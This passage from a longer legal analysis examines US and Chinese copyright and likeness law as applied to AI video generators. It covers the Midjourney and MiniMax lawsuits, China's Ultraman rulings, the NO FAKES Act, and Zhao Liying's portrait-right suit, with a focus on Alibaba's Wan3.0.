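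That leaves encouraging infringement as a basis for secondary liability. Before *Cox*, a studio could write to a developer about infringing clips and later argue that the developer knew about them and did nothing. Such a letter now helps much less in proving secondary liability, because knowledge alone is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority's limits had no basis in the Copyright Act or earlier decisions. She wrote that the majority's rule would let a provider knowingly sell an internet connection to a company whose website hosts only illegally obtained material, according to Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

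*Cox* did not change the rules on direct infringement or decide vicarious liability, a separate form of secondary liability for someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. Vicarious liability could suit a closed model quite well, since the operator charges for every video and can refuse any request.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and the court later combined their case with one from Warner Bros. The studios claim that Midjourney copied their characters in training and distributes more copies to subscribers in images and videos.

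In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the contributory infringement claim because of *Cox*. OpenAI had already succeeded with this strategy, according to *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026), a post on the AI copyright lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The request does not cover the direct infringement claim, so the case would continue even if the judge granted it.

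The two sides read the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision differently. Midjourney argues that a provider is not liable merely because some users use its service to infringe, and that the studios do not allege the encouragement that liability requires, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios reply that *Cox* limited the liability of internet providers but still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. They say their complaint includes such a claim. In its answer of 25 August, Midjourney accused the studios of relying on unreasonable inferences and on the conduct of third parties.

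The studios are right that Midjourney is very different from an internet provider. Cox carried files that its customers already had, whereas Midjourney's own model generates the pictures. But this difference mostly helps their direct infringement claim. To prove inducement, they still have to identify how Midjourney encouraged people to copy their characters.

Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on the request by 17 October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's list of posts about the case included no ruling in early December. The latest reported decision concerns evidence. On 29 September, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must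 declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out.

The studios will then be able to search the training data for their films instead of guessing from the model's output. They can't yet use the data to prove anything about other companies, but a similar order against another developer would make it possible to answer questions that outside tests can't.

Richlin had also ruled on evidence in June, refusing Midjourney's request to see every prompt the studios' lawyers had tried, including those that did not produce the pictures in the complaint. He said the unused prompts would reveal the lawyers' thinking. He called their number "infinitesimal" next to the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works, which the two sides planned to sample statistically.

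In *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), law professor Rebecca Tushnet criticises this decision, worrying that it makes it harder to find out how easily a model infringes. If the lawyers got ten copies from ten prompts, that would suggest that Midjourney's safeguards don't work, but ten copies from a thousand prompts would suggest that they mostly do. The sample of real users' prompts may be a better measure, because ordinary users are not trying to gather evidence for a lawsuit.

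### The studios' case against MiniMax

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, which runs the image and short-video generator Hailuo AI, in a federal court in California on 16 September 2025. It was the first such US lawsuit against a Chinese AI company, according to PetaPixel's *Disney and Universal Launch Copyright Lawsuit Against Popular Chinese AI Video Generator*.

The studios claim both direct and secondary infringement. Their complaint, *Disney v. Minimax* (2025), says that a subscriber who types a simple request for Darth Vader gets high-quality images and videos of him to download. It shows Hailuo's versions of Vader, Iron Man and Bart Simpson next to the originals. Piracy Monitor's *MiniMax* reported another example, generated from the request "Storm Trooper running into battle".

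The studios also have evidence from MiniMax's marketing. MiniMax called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", showed the studios' characters in advertisements on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram, and paid Instagram users to promote the service with the characters. The studios say they wrote to MiniMax before suing and that it carried on.

The plaintiffs want the court to stop the infringement and award up to $150,000 per work, the legal maximum for wilful infringement. The limit applies to each copyrighted work, not each clip, so a case over 50 works would carry a maximum of $7.5 million however many videos users had made. Copyright owners can instead choose to claim their actual losses and the infringer's profits.

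In December 2025, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. threatened to dismiss the studios' lawsuit against MiniMax because they had not shown that they had delivered it to the company within 90 days. The studios replied that the deadline doesn't apply to defendants abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

In April 2026 MiniMax argued that the court had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company. Nanonoble, the Singapore company the studios also sued, argued that registering a film does not automatically give a studio copyright in every character in it, as MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026) reported. Nanonoble also relied on *Cox*.

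Judge Blumenfeld rejected these arguments on 22 May. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he based jurisdiction on the Chinese company's application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark. No single state's courts had general power over the defendants, so he looked at their contacts with the United States as a whole. The finding was preliminary, and MiniMax may be able to challenge it later with more evidence.

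On copyright, the judge found that the complaint named dozens of characters distinctive enough for protection. He also accepted that clips made by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The advertising was enough to support the secondary claim because it could count as encouragement. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the studios still have to prove them.

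The MiniMax ruling shows how a secondary claim can survive *Cox*. MiniMax allegedly used the characters to sell its service. Midjourney denies doing anything comparable. *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reported the company's argument that there is no evidence it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it.

The case was still open on 29 August, when Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), which marks settlements, listed it without one. No later ruling, settlement or trial was known by early December.

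Alibaba owns part of MiniMax. Piracy Monitor names it as an investor alongside Tencent, and MiniMax's prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing put Alibaba's stake at about 13.7% before the share sale, though the figure may have changed since. The stake gave Alibaba a financial reason to follow the studios' case while it was preparing Wan3.0. A minority stake does not make Alibaba responsible for Hailuo, and the studios did not sue Alibaba.

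### The Ultraman rulings in China

In February 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the company behind a paid website that generated pictures of Ultraman from text prompts. The company had not trained the model itself but had bought access from another provider. The court still found that the company had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt Ultraman, and ordered it to filter prompts so that ordinary requests no longer produced pictures of him.

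The Chinese licensee of Ultraman asked for 300,000 yuan, but the court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model.

The court also said the company should have offered a way to complain, warned users not to infringe other people's rights, and labelled the pictures as AI-generated. The company had done none of this, so the court found it at fault.

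Later in 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court decided a case about an AI platform whose users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train LoRAs, the small add-ons that teach a model a new character. Other users could then generate more pictures with them. The court found the platform liable for helping the users who uploaded the pictures and awarded 30,000 yuan. It did not treat the platform as a direct infringer, because users had supplied the pictures. A higher court in Hangzhou upheld the decision that December.

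According to the Hangzhou court, the care a platform must take depends on factors like how its service works and makes money, how famous the character is, how obvious the infringement is, and what the platform has done to prevent it. Ultraman is very famous, and the pictures and add-ons were easy to find on the platform, so the company should have noticed them.

This is a much lower bar than the one in *Cox*, because a Chinese court can hold a platform responsible for infringement it should have known about, while an American court now requires intent. But both Chinese awards were tiny by American standards. Such rulings also do not bind other Chinese courts, although a court in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, might well follow the Hangzhou ruling.

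For Wan3.0, the Guangzhou decision would matter to outside platforms as well as to Alibaba, since a platform can't avoid liability just because someone else trained the model. Alibaba's usage policy for the Qwen app already warns users about protected characters, which covers part of what the court wanted, but Alibaba's filters would still have to work on ordinary requests.

### What a studio would have to show against Alibaba

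To sue in the United States, a studio would first have to show a connection between Alibaba and the country. This would probably be easier than it was with MiniMax, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Alibaba Cloud lists Virginia among the locations where customers can use Wan3.0. The studio would still have to sue the right company within the Alibaba group.

A claim about training would also be harder to bring in the United States, because US copyright law generally does not apply to copying done entirely abroad. If Alibaba collected the films and trained Wan3.0 only in China, the studio might have to sue over training there. A claim about output would be easier to bring in an American court, at least if a customer in the United States received the clip.

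The studio would then need clips of its characters, along with the full prompts and any reference files. Clips generated from text prompts alone would be the most useful, because they would support the claim that Alibaba made the copy and, to some extent, the claim about training.

A prompt that describes a character's appearance can easily weaken such evidence. 魏琳华 (2026), writing on DoNews, compared Wan3.0 with three other video models in November and asked for an office fight between Ling Ling and Xue Zhenzhu, two characters from a Chinese television drama. The prompt also described their clothes and one woman's curly hair and red lipstick, so even a close resemblance could come partly from the description.

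To hold Alibaba secondarily liable, a studio would need evidence that the company encouraged people to copy. Nobody has reported that Alibaba advertised Wan3.0 with Hollywood characters, as MiniMax allegedly did with Hailuo. Weak filters alone would probably not be enough after *Cox*. But Alibaba's error code for suspected infringement could help a studio argue that the company can block characters, which would matter for vicarious liability.

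| What the studio would have to show | What is public about Wan3.0 |
|---|---|
| Alibaba copied its films for training | Alibaba has not disclosed the training footage or any licences for it |
| The copying fell under US law | Alibaba has not disclosed where it trained the model |
| The model generates the superhero from text alone | No reported clip shows a Hollywood character |
| Alibaba encouraged users to copy characters | No such advertising has been reported |
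| Alibaba could have blocked the clip | An infringement error code exists, but not a list of the characters it covers |

A lawsuit could reveal some of the missing facts, though not quickly. The order on Midjourney's training data came more than 15 months after Disney's first complaint against the company. Evidence about users may be even harder to get. The studios can sample millions of Midjourney prompts, but Alibaba apparently keeps few records of what Wan3.0 users request and receive.

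## What protects an actor's face and voice in the United States and China?

An actor whose face appears in an AI video without permission would object under the right of publicity in the United States and the portrait right in China, not under copyright. The right of publicity comes from state law and mostly concerns commercial use. The NO FAKES Act, a bill to create a national right, had not become law by early December 2026. China's portrait right is in the Civil Code and requires consent even if nobody makes money.

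### Why the studio's claim is not enough

Copyright does not cover a face or a voice, so the actor in the six-dollar example would gain nothing if the studio won its case over the superhero. A licence from the studio would not give the user the right to use the actor's face.

In the 1990s Host International ran airport bars modelled on the television series *Cheers*, under a licence from Paramount, which owned the series. The bars had robot customers based on the characters Norm and Cliff. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played those roles, sued because the robots looked like the actors themselves. In 1997 the federal appeals court for the western states let their claims go to trial despite Paramount's permission.

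Actors give up some control when they appear in a film. In 1996 a California appeals court ruled that two actors could not use the right of publicity against a film's distributor, because copyright law governed their recorded performances. That rule doesn't apply well to a newly generated scene, since the actor never performed it. It could matter more if a user edited an existing film clip and changed only a line of dialogue.

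### California's right of publicity

Under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, the actor would have to show that:

- the defendant knowingly used their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness
- the use was on or in products, or served to advertise or sell something
- the actor had not consented beforehand
- the use caused harm

A successful plaintiff gets $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. The court can add punitive damages, and the losing side pays the winner's legal fees.

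An AI video of the actor recommending a brand of coffee would fit this statute well. A free clip like the Cruise–Pitt fight is much harder to fit, because the person who posts it may not be selling anything. California judges also recognise an older right, separate from the statute, which covers uses that benefit the defendant "commercially or otherwise". An actor could therefore argue that the clip brought its maker attention and work.

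The statute exempts news, public affairs, sports coverage and political campaigns. It does not mention parody or transformative works, but judges protect both under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The California Supreme Court set out the main test in 2001, in a case about T-shirts with a realistic charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. A work is protected if the artist has added enough creative material to make it more than a likeness. The court ruled that the drawing did not meet this test.

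In 2003 the same court applied the test and protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains. In 2011 an appeals court applied it and ruled against the makers of a video game with realistic figures of the band No Doubt, because the figures performed songs, which is what the real band was famous for.

A realistic AI video of an action star in a fight looks more like the No Doubt game than the worm comic. But films about real people have strong protection too. In 2018 an appeals court rejected a claim by the actress Olivia de Havilland over *Feud*, a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. The user could argue that an AI scene is another kind of film. I think that argument is weaker when the video shows the actor's own face, because viewers may believe the actor took part.

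California protects dead celebrities from digital replicas more clearly than living ones. Since January 2025, anyone who puts a digital replica of a dead performer into a film or sound recording without permission can owe at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. The heirs don't have to show that anyone used the replica to advertise something.

### Voices and Tennessee's 2024 law

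California's statute covers a person's actual voice but not an imitation. After the singer Bette Midler refused to appear in a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that the statute didn't cover the imitation but that an older, judge-made right protected Midler because her voice was distinctive and widely known. An unknown voice actor would find it harder to meet that condition.

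Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, covers imitations directly by defining a voice as a sound readily attributable to a particular person, whether actual or simulated. Even outside advertising, someone can be liable for making a person's voice or likeness available to the public if they know the person did not authorise it. The Act exempts news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

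The act also applies to tools, but only if their "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. That probably covers a website that only imitates one singer, but probably not Wan3.0, because customers can also use it for invented characters, landscapes and products.

The United States has no general federal right of publicity. Celebrities can bring a federal claim for false endorsement, but they must show that consumers are likely to think the celebrity approved a product or service. Such a claim is much more useful against the coffee video than against a fight scene.

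### The NO FAKES Act

The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act, which Senator Chris Coons introduced on 20 May, has eight Democratic and eight Republican Senate sponsors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June, as Donaldson (2026) reported for the law firm Holland & Knight. The House version is H.R. 8915, according to *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act as Broad Consensus Pushes Landmark*, a statement from the RIAA, the record industry's trade body, which supports the bill.

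The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as that individual, so a crude cartoon would not count. A person could license the right but not sell it during their lifetime, and a licence could last at most ten years unless a union agreement on digital replicas governed it. The licence would have to be in writing and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.

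The bill would apply to anyone who makes an unauthorised replica public. In the six-dollar example, the user would not be liable for generating the scene and keeping it private, but could be liable for posting it if they knew the actor had not agreed. Labelling the video as AI-generated would not be a defence under the bill.

Social media platforms would generally become liable only after a notice or court order. After a notice, a platform would have to remove the video as soon as feasible. A service built around user uploads would also have to remove later copies that match its digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file, but platforms would not have to search for other replicas. The minimum damages depend on the defendant:

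| Defendant | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |
| Other company | $25,000 per work |

A platform that ignored the rules would reach the damages limit for one video after 150 displays or copies. Actors could instead claim their losses plus the defendant's profits if that total were higher.

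The revised NO FAKES Act would give developers of general video models much better protection. A tool would violate it only if it was primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "specifically identified" people, had little other commercial use, or was advertised for that purpose. Otherwise, the developer would not be liable for replicas that users made public. The law firm Fenwick wrote in *Navigating AI Liability Under Revised NO FAKES Act* that the bill could add some certainty to the current patchwork of state laws.

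The bill would override state laws on digital replicas in expressive works such as films, but not laws that already existed on 2 January 2025. California's rule on dead performers, which took effect on 1 January 2025, would therefore survive, as would Tennessee's law.

On 30 September, Marsha Blackburn, the bill's leading Republican sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). No later vote by the full Senate was known as of early December. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In the meantime, performers can still use state law, as Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* points out.

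### The free-expression objection

Cruz worried that the bill might catch satire by The Onion or AI videos like those President Trump shares. Several senators had raised similar First Amendment concerns in committee but expected to resolve them before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Xin and Wang (2026) wrote in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* that xAI, the developer of Grok, also sued over a Minnesota law on AI deepfakes, especially intimate images, arguing that it interfered too much with free expression and AI-assisted creation.

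Supporters reply that the NO FAKES Act already exempts such speech. Its exceptions cover news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody, as well as documentary and biographical works that don't falsely suggest the person took part. None of them applies to sexually explicit replicas. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, the 2026 version also lets people file a counter-notice when a platform removes their videos. Anyone who knowingly sends a false takedown notice could owe at least $25,000.

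These exceptions would probably protect a satirist in court. I am less sure that they would keep a satirical video online, because a platform risks damages by leaving it up and usually risks little by removing it. To contest a removal, the satirist would have to sign the counter-notice in front of a notary and provide their own contact details for the complainant. The platform could then restore the video after at least 14 days, but the bill doesn't require it to. A joke about the news may be worthless by then, and an anonymous satirist may prefer not to reply.

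Still, a right without a takedown procedure would do little for an actor, because a lawsuit takes far longer than a video takes to spread. Congress could reduce the risk to satire by requiring platforms to restore a video after a valid counter-notice, unless the complainant sues.

### Faces and voices in China's Civil Code

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, defines a portrait as an external image by which people can identify a specific person. Article 1018 covers images in film, sculpture, painting and other media, so an AI-generated face can qualify even though no camera recorded it. Article 1019 forbids making, using or publishing someone's portrait without consent, unless the law provides otherwise. It separately forbids forging a portrait by technical means.

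An older Chinese law prohibited using a portrait "for profit" without consent. The Civil Code dropped the profit condition, so an actor can object to a free clip. Article 1020 allows some uses without consent, including necessary news reporting and limited personal study or art appreciation of portraits that are already public. The article does not mention parody, though a defendant could try to rely on its general exception for the public interest.

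Under China's Civil Code, even the copyright owner of a portrait may not publish or copy it without the consent of the person shown. If the user in the six-dollar example bought the photograph from its photographer, they would still need the actor's permission.

Li quotes Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer in Beijing, who says the test is whether the general public can identify the person, and that comments under a video can help show this. A generated face does not have to match any particular photograph. An actor whose features make up only 60% of a blended face could therefore win if viewers kept naming them, although a resemblance that only fans noticed might not be enough. Another lawyer, Lin Feiran, told China Youth Daily that judges can decide obvious cases themselves and use expert examination for disputed ones.

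Article 1023 of China's Civil Code extends the portrait rules to voices where they fit. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied it in the case of a voice actress whose recordings a software company had used to develop a text-to-speech product. The company got the recordings from a media firm that owned their copyright. The court decided that this copyright did not include permission to make an AI version of her voice, and ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan. The other defendants, including an app operator that had bought the product and was not at fault, did not have to pay damages.

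On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. China has no dedicated AI law, so the opinion explains how judges should apply existing laws. It says that a person who generates a recognisable digital image of someone without consent, and uses or publishes it, infringes their portrait right. Training on someone's voice without consent to produce recognisable imitations also infringes their rights. A user who gives Wan3.0 a short voice recording as a reference is not training the model in the usual sense, but Article 1023 may still apply.

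### Zhao Liying's lawsuit

Zhao Liying's lawsuit could test how these rules apply to a platform. Its three defendants include Beijing Bimo Liuxiang Technology, which operates the short-drama app Hongguo, and that company's sole shareholder, Beijing Douyin Information Service. According to China Youth Daily, Zhao alleges that some dramas on Hongguo used AI face swapping and blending to give characters her features, and that some used her portrait directly as cover art to attract viewers.

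Zhao's requests include an end to the infringement, removal of the dramas, a published apology, compensation and costs, according to DoNews' *85花顶流硬刚“短剧一哥”，红果遭遇肖像权大考*. The Mentougou District People's Court in Beijing heard the case online on 10 November. It had not published a ruling by 19 November, according to 三立娛樂星聞's *有夠狂！趙麗穎連抖音母公司也一起告 求償400萬、4.3萬部短劇慘遭清洗* (2026), and no outcome was known by early December. Ifeng Technology noted that no public court document confirmed the face swapping, so it remains Zhao's claim.

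Reports disagree on how much money Zhao wants from Hongguo. The Taiwanese outlet 三立娛樂星聞 gives 810,000 yuan, about $110,000. A week earlier, the Chinese newspaper Sanxiang Metropolis Daily had connected that sum to her separate case against a company in Henan province over infringing products. The earlier report is more convincing because it names the Henan company and describes what she wants it to stop selling. The amount she is seeking from Hongguo is therefore probably not public.

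Lin expects the two companies to have different defences. Hongguo reviews dramas before they appear, so removing infringing ones after a complaint may not protect it from liability. Douyin, as a storage service, may be protected if it removes them after a complaint, unless the infringement was obvious or its recommendation system helped the dramas spread. Zhao may also have sued Douyin because it owns the operator. Under Chinese company law, a sole shareholder can be liable for a company's debts if it can't prove that their assets are separate.

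The central disagreement is how much a platform should check before publication. A column in IT Times presented the argument that comparing every frame of every upload with celebrities' faces would cost too much. The opposing argument was that Hongguo had already shown it could find problem videos, but had done so only after earning money from the views. Hongguo removed 670 works on 6 April and another 3,522 within a week.

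Hongguo said it checked 15,000 works for the first of those removals, so about 4.5% broke its rules on source material. By 19 November, after Zhao's lawsuit became public, it had removed, blocked or corrected more than 43,000 works, according to 三立娛樂星聞. These numbers include works that had nothing to do with Zhao, but they are strong evidence that such checks are possible.

On 9 November, the day before the hearing, Hongguo launched a tool that lets producers submit proof of their rights to a virtual character before publication. This would help honest producers, but it would keep out unauthorised faces only if Hongguo also refused characters without such proof.

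Other actors have complained mostly through public statements. According to DoNews, the main wave came in March and April 2026, when several actors' studios objected to AI dramas on Hongguo. The voice actress Ji Guanlin told Li that people had used her voice and many colleagues' voices without permission. China's broadcasting regulator then began a two-month campaign on 1 November against the theft of faces and voices in short dramas.

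Awards in decided cases have been modest. In July, before the Hongguo hearing, 第一现场's *赵丽颖维权胜诉获赔3万* (2026) reported that Zhao had won 30,000 yuan (about $4,000) and an apology from a household chemicals seller, which could still appeal. The case concerned her portrait and name, and the report did not mention AI. Ifeng Technology also describes a case about an AI face-swap drama, in which the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a company showing such a drama can be liable if it fails to review it reasonably. The report does not give the damages.

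### Consent, money and defendants

The American column below describes current state law and leaves out the NO FAKES Act.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| When does someone need consent? | Usually for advertising or products; in Tennessee also for knowingly making a likeness public | For making, using or publishing a recognisable image, with limited exceptions |
| Does the use have to be commercial? | Usually, under California's statute | No |
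| Can the actor sue the user? | Yes, if the use meets the state's conditions | Yes |
| Can the actor sue an app? | Depends on the state, what the app knew and its federal immunity | Yes, if it ignored a notice or should have known |
| Can the actor sue a general model's developer? | Possibly, but the law is unsettled | Yes, if it ignored a notice or was otherwise at fault |
| What can the actor win? | A court order, losses, profits and sometimes punitive damages | A court order, an apology and compensation |

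An actor imitated in a free, non-commercial clip has a stronger claim in China than in the United States, but may win very little money. A successful American claim over an advertisement can bring much more, such as the $400,000 a jury awarded Midler. Some actors may want an apology more than money, but American courts rarely order one.

The federal immunity in the table comes from section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims about what their users post. The section has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree on whether this includes state publicity rights. The NO FAKES Act would count as an intellectual property law, so the exception would cover claims brought under it.

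### Which claims could reach Alibaba?

In the United States, most likeness claims over a Wan3.0 clip would probably succeed only against the user or the company that used the clip in an advertisement, not against Alibaba. If a user uploads an actor's photograph, Alibaba can argue that it never chose to use that person's likeness. Tennessee's rule on tools and the NO FAKES Act would probably not change this, since Wan3.0 is a general video model.

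As with film characters, the actor would have a better case if Wan3.0 produced their face from a name alone. They could argue that Alibaba sells a product containing their likeness, but California's statute would still require them to show that Alibaba used the likeness knowingly. The claim would be strongest if Alibaba put the actor's face in its own advertising, which nobody has reported.

In July 2025, a New York court let two voice actors continue with similar publicity claims against Lovo, a company that allegedly sold AI copies of their voices under other names. Because Lovo had made and offered those particular voices itself, the ruling helps actors less against a company whose customers upload a different face or voice each time.

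In China, an actor has a clearer way to hold the developer liable. The Supreme People's Court's opinion makes a user liable for maliciously prompting an AI service to produce infringing content. According to People's Daily, the service provider can also be liable if the rights holder notifies it and it doesn't promptly take steps such as stopping the content or blocking the prompts. The provider could be Alibaba or an outside platform that offers Wan3.0 to the public.

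A letter to Alibaba would therefore matter more in China than in the United States. The letter would not have to identify the user, which helps because Alibaba apparently keeps few records of what people generate. But to block uploads as well as prompts, Alibaba would have to compare photographs with the actor's face. The opinion does not specify whether the duty to act goes that far.

The opinion generally allows developers to train models on lawfully public personal information within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused. Developers need consent if the use has a major effect on the person's rights. An actor could send Alibaba a refusal now, but that would not undo the training Wan3.0 has already had.

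An American actor might not benefit from these Chinese rules even in a Chinese court. For online infringements of portrait rights, China's statute on foreign-related disputes requires judges to apply the law of the place where the victim usually lives. A judge in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, could apply California law to a claim by an actor living in Los Angeles.
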